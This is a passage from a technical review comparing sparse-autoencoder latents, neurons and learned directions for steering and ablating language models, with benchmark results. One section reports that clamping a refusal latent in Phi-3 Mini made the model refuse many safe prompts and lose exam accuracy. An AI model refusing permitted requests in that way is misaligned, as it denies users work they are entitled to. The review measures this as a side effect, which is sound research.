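The last row is a natural baseline because swapping the entire vector doesn't separate the attributes. Latents clearly beat this baseline only for the continent. For the country in Gemma-2-2B and the language in Llama-3.1-8B, they did no better than swapping the entire vector. In every column, residual coordinates scored higher than latents or within about a point of them. Averaging over layers instead of taking the best one gives similar results. Mueller and colleagues conclude that latents are no better than ordinary coordinates for locating known concepts.

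Results on another task in the same benchmark suggest one reason. The model answers a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the edit should change which position it takes the answer from. If the correct option is fourth in one prompt and second in the other, the edited model should give the letter of the second option. In Gemma-2-2B, a mask over residual coordinates achieved this in 84 percent of cases, a mask over latents in 65 percent, and swapping the entire vector in 77 percent.

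With a perfect SAE, a mask that swapped every latent would match swapping the entire vector and would also score 77. The 12-point shortfall must therefore come from the reconstruction error or from how the mask was trained, which used only about 110 examples. Keeping the error term would not fix the reconstruction problem, because the error comes from the original prompt and may carry information about the old answer. This may be why keeping it slightly lowered the RAVEL scores in *SAEBench*.

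Residual coordinates can do this well, even though nothing makes a concept line up with them, because a trained mask can choose coordinates whose side effects cancel. Suppose swapping one coordinate changes the country's readout by 1 and the continent's by 1, while swapping another changes the country's by 1 and the continent's by −1. Neither coordinate is specific to the country, but swapping both changes the country's readout by 2 and leaves the continent's unchanged. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, which allows many such combinations.

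Cancellation of this kind protects only what the mask was trained to preserve. If a mask is trained to preserve a city's continent and language, nothing in training pushes it to preserve the city's time zone, let alone grammar or arithmetic. Cancellation could also occur with masks over latents, though there is less scope for it because few latents are active at any token. A good RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that a mask over either neurons or latents leaves unrelated behaviour undamaged.

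The results also depend on which SAEs the researchers chose. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope predate the Matryoshka SAEs that led in *SAEBench*, and none of these studies compared a Matryoshka SAE with residual coordinates on RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues also did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team achieved significant gains on this part of the benchmark with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Linear units of any kind may therefore not be the best way to separate related facts.

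### Neurons inside the MLP block

Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate of any hidden vector a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. In all the RAVEL comparisons above, the swapped neurons were coordinates of the residual stream. This choice is practical because the stream carries everything the model has computed about a city, whereas a single MLP block adds only part of it, so swapping neurons in one block might have little effect on the country the model gives. But because the comparisons used only the residual stream, they don't show how latents compare with neurons in the MLP's hidden layer.

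Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the choice matters a great deal. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that does most of the work on a task. They scored each circuit with two ablations, in which they replaced a unit's activation with its average over similar sentences. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Then

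$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{all but circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where the subscripts say which units remain intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is sufficient by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

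Circuits made of neurons from the MLP's hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. This makes sense because each output coordinate is a weighted sum over all the hidden neurons, so a signal that a few neurons carry spreads over the whole output vector. The hidden layer also has a privileged basis, which the output lacks.

Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents to account for the same ability in Pythia-70M. The neurons they counted were not in the hidden layer, which probably explains part of the gap.

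The method for ranking units accounted for another part. To build a circuit, a researcher estimates how much each unit contributes to $m$ and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between two inputs. With this ranking, Arora and colleagues still needed somewhat more neurons than latents. They then tried a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants and scores a unit by

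$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the unit's activation between a sentence and its counterpart with the other grammatical number. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap to latents closed. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 such neurons at every token. The new ranking helped latents only slightly for SAEs on the MLP's output and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream.

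In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits of hidden neurons were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and close in size to circuits of latents. Making the SAE for Gemma-2-2B four times wider made little difference. The comparison is limited because the SAEs were trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues did not test an SAE trained on the hidden layer itself.

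### Steering small groups of neurons

A small circuit is more useful if its neurons do something recognisable. To check whether they do, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They set aside 12 neurons that appeared in the circuit for every task. From the 257 remaining for this question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

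They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a negative factor flips the activations' sign. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

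Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a strong effect by itself. By scaling it by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same form, the researchers could in most cases switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that single MLP neurons can have large, interpretable effects, which were not seen in the 2023 tests on GPT-2 XL.

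These experiments measured only the targeted behavior. For the single neuron, the researchers recorded the probabilities of three answers: the capital, the state and the city named in the question. They did not test whether the same change affects questions about national capitals, other uses of the word "capital", or text unrelated to geography. Changing a neuron whose description mentions state capitals in general would probably affect at least some of these.

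### From small circuits to side effects

Sparse circuits weaken one argument against ablating neurons, which is that removing a behaviour that depends on thousands of neurons would disturb a large part of the model. A completeness near 0 with 200 neurons means that a much smaller edit can be enough, at least for subject-verb agreement. The 55 neurons that Marks and colleagues ablated to remove gender might also have worked better if they had been chosen from the hidden layer with a better ranking, but none of these studies tested that.

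But the harm caused by removing a circuit depends on how often its units are active as well as how many there are. Suppose a circuit of 200 latents and a circuit of 200 neurons both account for a behaviour. In ordinary text, each latent fires on 0.1 percent of tokens and each neuron on 10 percent, all independently. With the error term kept, zeroing all the latents would change the activations at about 18 percent of tokens. Zeroing all the neurons would change them at practically every token, and would remove 20 active neurons at a typical one. These firing rates are invented, and a comparison of side effects would have to start by measuring the real ones.

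The automatic descriptions of the neurons suggest that many have more than one role. According to its description, one neuron in the agreement circuit activates positively on production processes in chemistry and negatively on French verb forms such as "pourrait". Another neuron helps Llama-3.1-8B add numbers whose sum ends in 7, but its description mentions years such as 1797 in texts about US presidents. Ablating that neuron to impair arithmetic could also make the model worse at dates. Such descriptions are often unreliable, so they are only weak evidence of what an ablation would do.

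Arora and colleagues' method of counting units also makes the circuits look smaller than the edit a researcher would need in practice. They count the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so ablating one unit leaves the neuron active elsewhere in the sentence. Someone removing a behaviour from a model usually can't know in advance at which token it will arise, so they have to switch the neuron off at every token.

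Replacing activations with their average is also less disruptive than setting them to zero. If a neuron has the same value in all the test sentences, replacing it with its average changes nothing, even if the neuron is essential for reading English. Neurons from the hidden layer still gave the smallest circuits under zero ablation, so the ranking of the units does not depend on this choice, but the amount of collateral damage may well depend on it.

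A researcher could compare side effects directly by ablating hidden neurons and latents until verb agreement fails equally often in both cases, then measuring the loss on unrelated text. *The Knowledge Microscope* measured side effects for hidden neurons, but by editing weights and without matching the size of the edits. The table shows what the studies in this section counted as a neuron and what they checked besides the target.

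| Study | What "neuron" refers to | What the test checked apart from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Residual coordinate at the last token of the entity's name | Other attributes of the same entity |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Residual coordinate at the city's token | The city's continent or country |
| *SAEBench* | No neurons in the RAVEL test; residual coordinates and MLP neurons in tests of activation | Other attributes of the same entity, for latents only |
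| Mueller and colleagues | Any hidden coordinate; residual coordinates in the comparisons with latents | Other attributes of the same city, in the RAVEL task |
| Arora and colleagues | Neuron in the MLP's hidden layer, compared with coordinates of the MLP output, attention output and residual stream | Nothing outside the task |

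## Latents compared with single learned directions

DAS separated a city's country from its continent better than latents or neurons did, but researchers have to train it on the results of edits. Simpler methods learn a single direction from texts with and without a concept. These methods are the closest alternatives to latents, because a latent's decoder vector is also a direction in the same space. The two approaches differ in how researchers find the vector and in which tokens the edit affects.

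### Learning a direction from contrasting examples

The simplest method is the difference of means. The researcher averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not:

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}.$$

A linear probe trained on the same examples instead learns a vector $w$ for which $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

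The two methods can produce different vectors. Suppose concept A lies along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated concept B along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If B is equally common in both sets of texts, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A good probe for A must be unaffected by B, so its vector is $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to B. This vector is excellent for detecting A but poor for adding. If later layers detect B equally well, they measure it along $(0, 1)$, at right angles to A. Adding the difference of means then leaves their measurement of B unchanged, while adding the probe's vector lowers it by 0.6.

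The difference of means has its own weakness because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If B were stronger by 0.5 in the texts that contain A, the difference would be $(1.3, 0.4)$, and adding it would also raise the reading of B by 0.4.

To strengthen a concept, the researcher adds $\alpha w$ to the activation, usually at every token. Clamping a latent to a high value $c$ is similar, because wherever the latent would have been inactive, the edit adds $c\,d$, where $d$ is the decoder vector. Most published comparisons with learned directions are about strengthening concepts. They show which vectors work better for that, but they don't test the main advantage latents should have in ablation, which is that zeroing them leaves unrelated text unaffected.

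### Latents and simple baselines in AxBench

The largest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. *AxBench* added each latent's decoder vector to the activations, just as it did with the learned directions.

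They then steered the model while it answered general instructions, and a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For instance, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1} = 1.5,$$

and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

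They also tested how well each method could detect the concept. In the table, detection is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
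| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detected the concept in the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means beat the labelled latent on 58.7 percent of concepts, counting ties as half. Its advantage was largest in the earlier layer of each model and nearly vanished in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 0.158 and the latent scored 0.140. Both methods scored low on a scale that goes up to 2. Asking the model to include the concept scored several times higher than either.

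Vectors that detected a concept well did not always steer well. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, which is expected if its vector avoids interference as described above. Choosing a latent by its detection score instead of its label greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. ReFT-r1, whose training includes the effect of the added vector on the model's output, steered much better. That kind of training is not enough by itself, because another direction trained to make the example responses more likely had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026.

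AxBench's ratings for fluency and for following the instruction measure unwanted damage, but its overall score is a harmonic mean that combines them with the rating for the target concept, so it doesn't show side effects separately. A vector that leaves the response unchanged scores 0, as does one that turns it into gibberish. Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept rating against the instruction rating as the steering strength varied. With every method, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction. ReFT-r1 achieved the highest concept rating at any given level of relevance, so its advantage holds at equal damage by that measure.

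The latents and the learned directions at least acted in the same layers. In tests by Luo and colleagues, matching the layers had reversed the latents' apparent advantage in Gemma-2-9B. Latents also seemed better in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but for those models the researchers tested only a direction acting in all layers.

The difference of means may have been at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote the example responses with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. The direction probably also captured differences between the two models' writing. The latents did poorly partly because their automatic labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

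### Choosing latents for their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had tested the wrong latents. As described earlier, they found that latents that track the input well often have little effect on the output. To find latents suitable for steering, they first list the 20 words that a latent's decoder vector most directly promotes. They then amplify the latent strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". Among the 20 words, they take the one that now ranks highest in the model's predictions and compute

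$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p,$$

where $r$ is the word's rank, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without the edit. Computing it takes little more than one run of the model and needs no labelled examples.

They repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

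| Vectors | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1, repeated test | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, original test | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, original test | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Within the same test, selection raised the score by 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe also includes the difference between the first two rows, which arose before any selection and accounts for three quarters of the total gain in layer 31.

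Changes in the test could explain it. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose one response ignores the concept but is otherwise perfect (0, 2, 2), and another includes the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2). Each response scores 0, so their average is 0. The averaged ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.2.

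The learned directions did not benefit from any of these changes, because Arad and colleagues took the directions' scores from the original paper. The directions were also scored on all the concepts, while the selected latents were scored only on concepts whose latents had passed the filter. The experiment shows that some latents steer much better than the average latent and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but it does not establish that these latents steer better than a difference of means for the same concepts.

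Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each latent to the tag that best fitted the posts on which it fired. They kept the best matches, up to 50 per forum and layer, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, did in AxBench, but below prompting.

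Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, so latents with accurate labels often have the expected effect, and poor labels probably explain much of their poor results in AxBench. This narrows the gap that Arad and colleagues had emphasised between tracking a concept and affecting the output. But the method needs labelled data, just as a difference of means does, so it loses one of the main advantages of SAEs. The tags that survived were also common topics with a well-matched latent, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute a difference of means for them. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage", more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a model in production.

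The latent with the best statistical score may not be the best one to edit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the top-scoring latents did not give the best steering, and that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well. This would make sense if the SAE had split one concept among several latents. A learned direction avoids that problem by combining the pieces in one vector.

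### Estimating an edit's effect with gradients

The argument of Guo and colleagues that ordinary activations cannot determine the effects of an edit applies to learned directions too. A difference of means and a probe are both computed from activations and labels, without testing what happens when someone edits the model. To estimate the effect of zeroing a latent, Guo and colleagues use gradients:

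$$\Delta F \approx -\sum_t z_t\, d\cdot\nabla_t F.$$

Here $F$ is the log-probability of the answer, $z_t$ is the latent's activity at token $t$, and $\nabla_t F$ measures how sensitive $F$ is to the activation at that token. A single backward pass gives the estimate for every latent on a given prompt.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method selected and ranked 39 latents for the task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradients predicted both results closely. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider tests agree with it. In 28 comparisons across four models, the gradient estimate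 identified the latent with the strongest steering effect 16 times, the statistical method three times, and the size of the probe's coefficient once.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the edit. It worked well when steering moved the activation by as much as a latent's highest observed activity, but at five times that size, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half of the estimate.

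These tests concern the target answer, and a latent with a larger effect on that answer does not necessarily have smaller side effects. Choosing latents by this estimate alone might favour those that affect everything. But the formula also works if $F$ is the log-probability of an answer to an unrelated question, so a researcher could use it to look for latents with a large effect on the target and a small one elsewhere.

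### Damage from strengthening a single latent

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the side effects of making a model more likely to refuse unsafe requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. Fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens of one typical refusal. The researchers clamped candidates from this group to a high value and chose the latent that increased refusals most consistently. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so poor reconstruction cannot explain the damage they measured.

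They compared two clamp values with the unedited model and with attention steering, which makes some attention heads focus on a safety instruction. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Unedited | Latent clamped to 10 | Latent clamped to 12 | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 91.6 |
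| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 56.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 56.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 69.1 |

The model's extra refusals of safe prompts are unsurprising, but its lower exam scores are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the benchmark questions, so the model was trying to answer and getting more questions wrong. Accuracy fell in every subject area of MMLU, including mathematics. With the latent clamped to 12, accuracy was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the model chose option C much more often than any other.

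The damage also grew much faster than the benefit. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusal of unsafe prompts by about 5 points but lowered the MMLU score by another 23 points and the GSM8K score by another 34.

Clamping the latent to 10 and attention steering made the model refuse almost the same share of unsafe prompts, so their side effects can be compared directly. Both lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by similar amounts. Clamping the latent caused fewer refusals of safe prompts but a larger drop in TruthfulQA accuracy. A system prompt asking the model to consider safety left exam scores almost unchanged but raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to only 69.5 percent. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a difference-of-means direction, so their results do not show whether a learned direction would have done less harm.

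Strengthening a latent for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini made the model bring up philosophy in unrelated answers and sometimes lowered benchmark scores even more than strengthening the refusal latent did. Clamping a refusal latent in Llama-3.1-8B also lowered accuracy, from 68.0 to 59.1 percent on MMLU and from 78.9 to 60.7 percent on GSM8K.

Constant clamping probably contributed to all of this damage, because even a maths question that would never activate the refusal latent receives the full vector at every token. The damage is therefore good evidence that these decoder vectors affect unrelated abilities when added at high strength, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of zeroing the same latents.

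### Biases and opinions that shift together

Exam scores can also stay stable while other behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet, steering with each at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical questions changed little for every latent. Stronger steering in either direction lowered accuracy sharply.

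At steering strengths that seemed safe, steering with one latent often changed answers on other topics. A latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised measured gender bias by 10 percent as its strength went from −5 to 5. It also raised age bias by 13 percent, although it does not necessarily fire on text about age. A latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, as expected, and anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent. The latent for immigration changed immigration answers by only 3.9 percent.

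Overlapping decoder vectors could cause such shifts, but so could correlations between opinions that the model learned in training. Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in political writing, so the model may predict one from the other. Even a vector that perfectly represented opposition to abortion could then change the answers about immigration. A learned direction would have the same side effect, perhaps a larger one if the texts used to learn it expressed both opinions.

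Some of the broad effects were beneficial. Strengthening latents for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested. The multiple-perspectives latent lowered measured age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent. The neutrality latent may have slightly lowered accuracy on the bias test's questions.

The researchers did not compare latents with learned directions. In a preliminary test, prompts affected the target and other topics about as much as latents did. The researchers estimated the model's choices from only ten sampled answers per question, so small differences are uncertain. They applied steering to both the user's question and the model's response, which may have changed how the model understood the question.

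### Predicting side effects before steering

An SAE can help researchers reduce side effects even if they don't edit its latents. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, let a model write text with and without a steering vector and used an SAE to measure which latents became more or less active. From many such measurements, they learned an approximately linear relationship between a vector and its effects on the latents, which let them construct a vector predicted to activate a chosen latent while changing the others as little as possible.

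Duan tried to predict which existing latents would steer cleanly, using the statistics described earlier on geometry, joint firing and direct effects on the output. For each model, Duan fitted a regression to the measured side effects and tested it on latents left out of the fit. The regression predicted how many later latents would move noticeably and how consistent the effect on the output would be across texts. Duan reports its accuracy as a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

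In a further test on new texts, Duan steered with 25 to 32 latents predicted to be clean and the same number predicted to be messy. The last column shows how much lower the clean group's side effects were, relative to the effect on the output.

| Model | Correlation, later latents moved | Correlation, consistency | Reduction in side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.59 | 4% (not statistically clear) |
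| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.45 | 26% |

The predictions can narrow down a list of candidates, but they cannot replace testing. For the number of latents moved, the regression explains 14% to 40% of the variation in rank (the squared correlations). Some of this may come from predicting which latents have large effects of any kind, since the count was not divided by the size of the effect. When it is, as in the last column, only GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B show a clear practical benefit. Even that benefit is measured between the latents predicted to be best and worst, so the gain over choosing at random is probably smaller.

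The regression also saves only some of the work, because someone has to steer with a few hundred latents in each new model before it can predict the rest. The most useful statistics differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. When Duan switched to a wider SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the statistics still predicted the results, but less accurately, and selecting clean latents helped less reliably.

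Duan's interventions were also small, adding each decoder vector once, at strength 1 and only at the last token. In the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Duan used, a vector at this strength is less than 1 percent as long as a typical activation. In GPT-2 small, the reduction in side effects had already weakened at strength 2. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in Gemma-2-9B to values between 100 and 575, so a latent with few side effects in Duan's test could still do considerable damage at the strengths used to change a model's behaviour.

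## Zeroing, damping or clamping the chosen unit

Researchers who suppress a unit must choose what value to give it, and most set it to zero. Zeroing can have almost no effect or far too large an effect, depending on the values the unit normally takes. The choice of value can also reverse the result of a comparison between latents and neurons.

### Zeroing and shifting the same coordinates

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied how multilingual BERT, an early transformer, represents grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. They worked with residual coordinates, the 768 numbers in a word's vector as it leaves a layer. One method ranked the coordinates by how much their average values differed between, for example, masculine and feminine words. They then edited the top-ranked coordinates and checked which word the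 model predicted.

In most tests, zeroing about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the predictions. Zeroing more caused errors, but the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or meaningless punctuation, and rarely another form of the same word. In some tests, zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

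They also tried translation, which shifts each coordinate from its average for one label towards its average for another:

$$a_j' = a_j + \alpha_j\,(\mu_j^{\text{new}} - \mu_j^{\text{old}}).$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Translating 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49 percent of predictions wrong. The intended change, the right word in the wrong gender, occurred in 37 percent of all predictions, and the other 12 percent were side effects. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates made 1 percent of predictions wrong, and none of those errors was the intended change.

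Zeroing did so little partly because the researchers did not hide any words, so the model only had to repeat a word it could see. The translations were also much larger edits than zeroing. Suppose a coordinate averages 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Zeroing moves a typical masculine word by 0.2, which leaves it well within the normal range. Translating it with a factor of 8 moves it by 2.4, to more than four standard deviations above the feminine average. Larger factors produced more of the intended changes but also more errors of other kinds.

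### What each operation does to an activation

In the table below, $a$ is the unit's activation, $\mu$ is its average on some reference text, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are its average and standard deviation on text that contains the target concept.

| Operation | New value | When the value is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | When the unit is rarely near zero |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | When the unit rarely takes its average value |
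| Translation | $a + \alpha(\mu^{\text{new}} - \mu_c)$ | When $\alpha$ is large |
| Range masking | $0$ if $a$ is within $\tau\sigma_c$ of $\mu_c$, otherwise $a$ | As for zero ablation, but only on inputs in the range |
| Proportional damping | $\alpha a$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 | When the unit rarely takes values between 0 and $a$ |
| Clamping | $c$ | When $c$ lies beyond the values that ordinary text produces |

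Zero is the most common value of a latent, so zeroing one never gives it an unusual value. A residual coordinate may have an average far from zero, and zeroing it then produces a value that later layers seldom receive. Mean ablation avoids this for coordinates but suits latents less well. If a latent fires at 10 on 1 percent of tokens, its average is 0.1, so mean ablation raises it from zero to 0.1 on the other 99 percent. Clamping a latent to a negative value, as unlearning studies often do, always takes it outside its normal range, because its encoder never outputs negative numbers.

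Individually normal values can also form an abnormal combination. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, setting one to its average while the other is high gives the later layers a vector that no text produces.

### Suppressing a coordinate only in the target's range

A polysemantic unit may respond to several concepts with different strengths. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used these differences in a method called NeuronLens. They recorded residual coordinates on labelled texts, such as news stories about sport or business, and found that a coordinate's values for any one concept roughly follow a bell curve. NeuronLens zeroes the coordinate only if its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's average.

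The researchers had models classify texts and suppressed one class at a time near the end of the network. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort encyclopedia entries into the 14 categories of the DBpedia dataset, then edited half of the coordinates. Zeroing these coordinates on every input lowered accuracy by 81 points on the target category and by 15.4 points on the others. Range masking lowered it by 78.2 and 1.5 points. Because the two methods had nearly equal effects on the target category, their side effects can be compared fairly, and those of range masking were about a tenth as large.

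The benefit was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, which classified the texts from a few examples in its prompt. Haider and colleagues edited 30 percent of its coordinates with several operations. The table averages their results over the 14 DBpedia categories. Before the edit, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0 and its accuracy was 100 percent because they kept only texts that it classified correctly.

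| Operation | Accuracy drop, target (points) | Accuracy drop, other categories (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, all inputs | 98 | 90 | 5.2 |
| Zeroing, within range | 98 | 66 | 0.9 |
| Mean ablation, all inputs | 94 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Mean ablation, within range | 94 | 41 | 0.5 |
| Fixed damping, all inputs | 71 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Fixed damping, within range | 70 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive damping, within range | 69 | 19 | 0.5 |

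Fixed damping multiplies every activation by the same factor (the paper gives both 0.5 and 0.125). Adaptive damping sets an activation at the centre of the range to zero, halves one at the edge, and scales those in between according to their distance from the centre.

With each of the first three operations, restricting the edit to the range barely changed the target effect, but it reduced the damage to other categories by about a quarter to a third and the rise in perplexity by roughly four fifths or more. Perplexity probably rose less because a coordinate's value on ordinary text often lies outside the range, where the edit does nothing. Similarly, ablating a latent does not affect unrelated text on which the latent is inactive.

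Mean ablation raised perplexity more than zeroing did, although it is supposed to be the gentler operation. When the target was a news topic, the increase was more than 20 for mean ablation and about 6 for zeroing. But on DBpedia, mean ablation did less harm to the other categories, so the ranking of the two operations depends on the measure.

Even with range masking, Llama lost 66 points of accuracy on categories that should have been unaffected. The masked range is wide, extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the target concept's average. If another concept has the same spread, 31 percent of its activations fall inside that range when its average is three standard deviations away, and 93 percent do when it is one standard deviation away. In Llama, the activations for pairs of emotions overlapped by more than 75 percent in 42 percent of comparisons and by less than 25 percent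 in only 4 percent. In GPT-2, where range masking worked best, 67 percent of comparisons between DBpedia categories had an overlap below 25 percent.

The benefit of range masking also depends on the layer. In GPT-2's last layer, range masking lowered accuracy on non-target emotions by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 6 for zeroing. Two layers earlier, range masking lowered this accuracy by 23 points, compared with 14 for zeroing, although it also removed more of the target emotion.

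### Subtracting or projecting out a direction

The choice of operation matters for directions too. Haider and colleagues computed differences of means for four news topics in Llama-3.2-3B. Subtracting twice the difference in layer 14 raised perplexity by 0.9 to 1.4 and lowered accuracy on the target topic by at least 98 points for three of the topics and by only 3 for the fourth. Projecting out a difference-of-means direction in the same layer raised perplexity by 900 to 1,070 and destroyed the model's ability to classify nearly every topic.

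Unlike subtraction, projection also removes the component that all texts share along the direction. Suppose activations have an average component of 50 along the direction and the topics differ by only 2. Subtracting twice the difference leaves an average of 46, whereas projection leaves 0. The shared component may have been very large here, perhaps because of massive activations. A researcher who tried only projection might have concluded that the direction was useless for removing a topic.

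### Damping by how well a unit detects the target

A researcher can also damp each unit according to how closely it tracks the target. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a method of this kind, AURA, for making models produce less toxic text. It first measures the probability that the unit is more active on a random text with the concept than on one without it. This probability, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a unit that carries no information and 1 for a perfect detector. AURA then multiplies the unit's activation by

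$$\alpha = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

if the AUROC is above 0.5, and leaves the unit unchanged otherwise. A unit with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20 percent of its activation. The factor is the same for every text, so a researcher can build it permanently into the model's weights.

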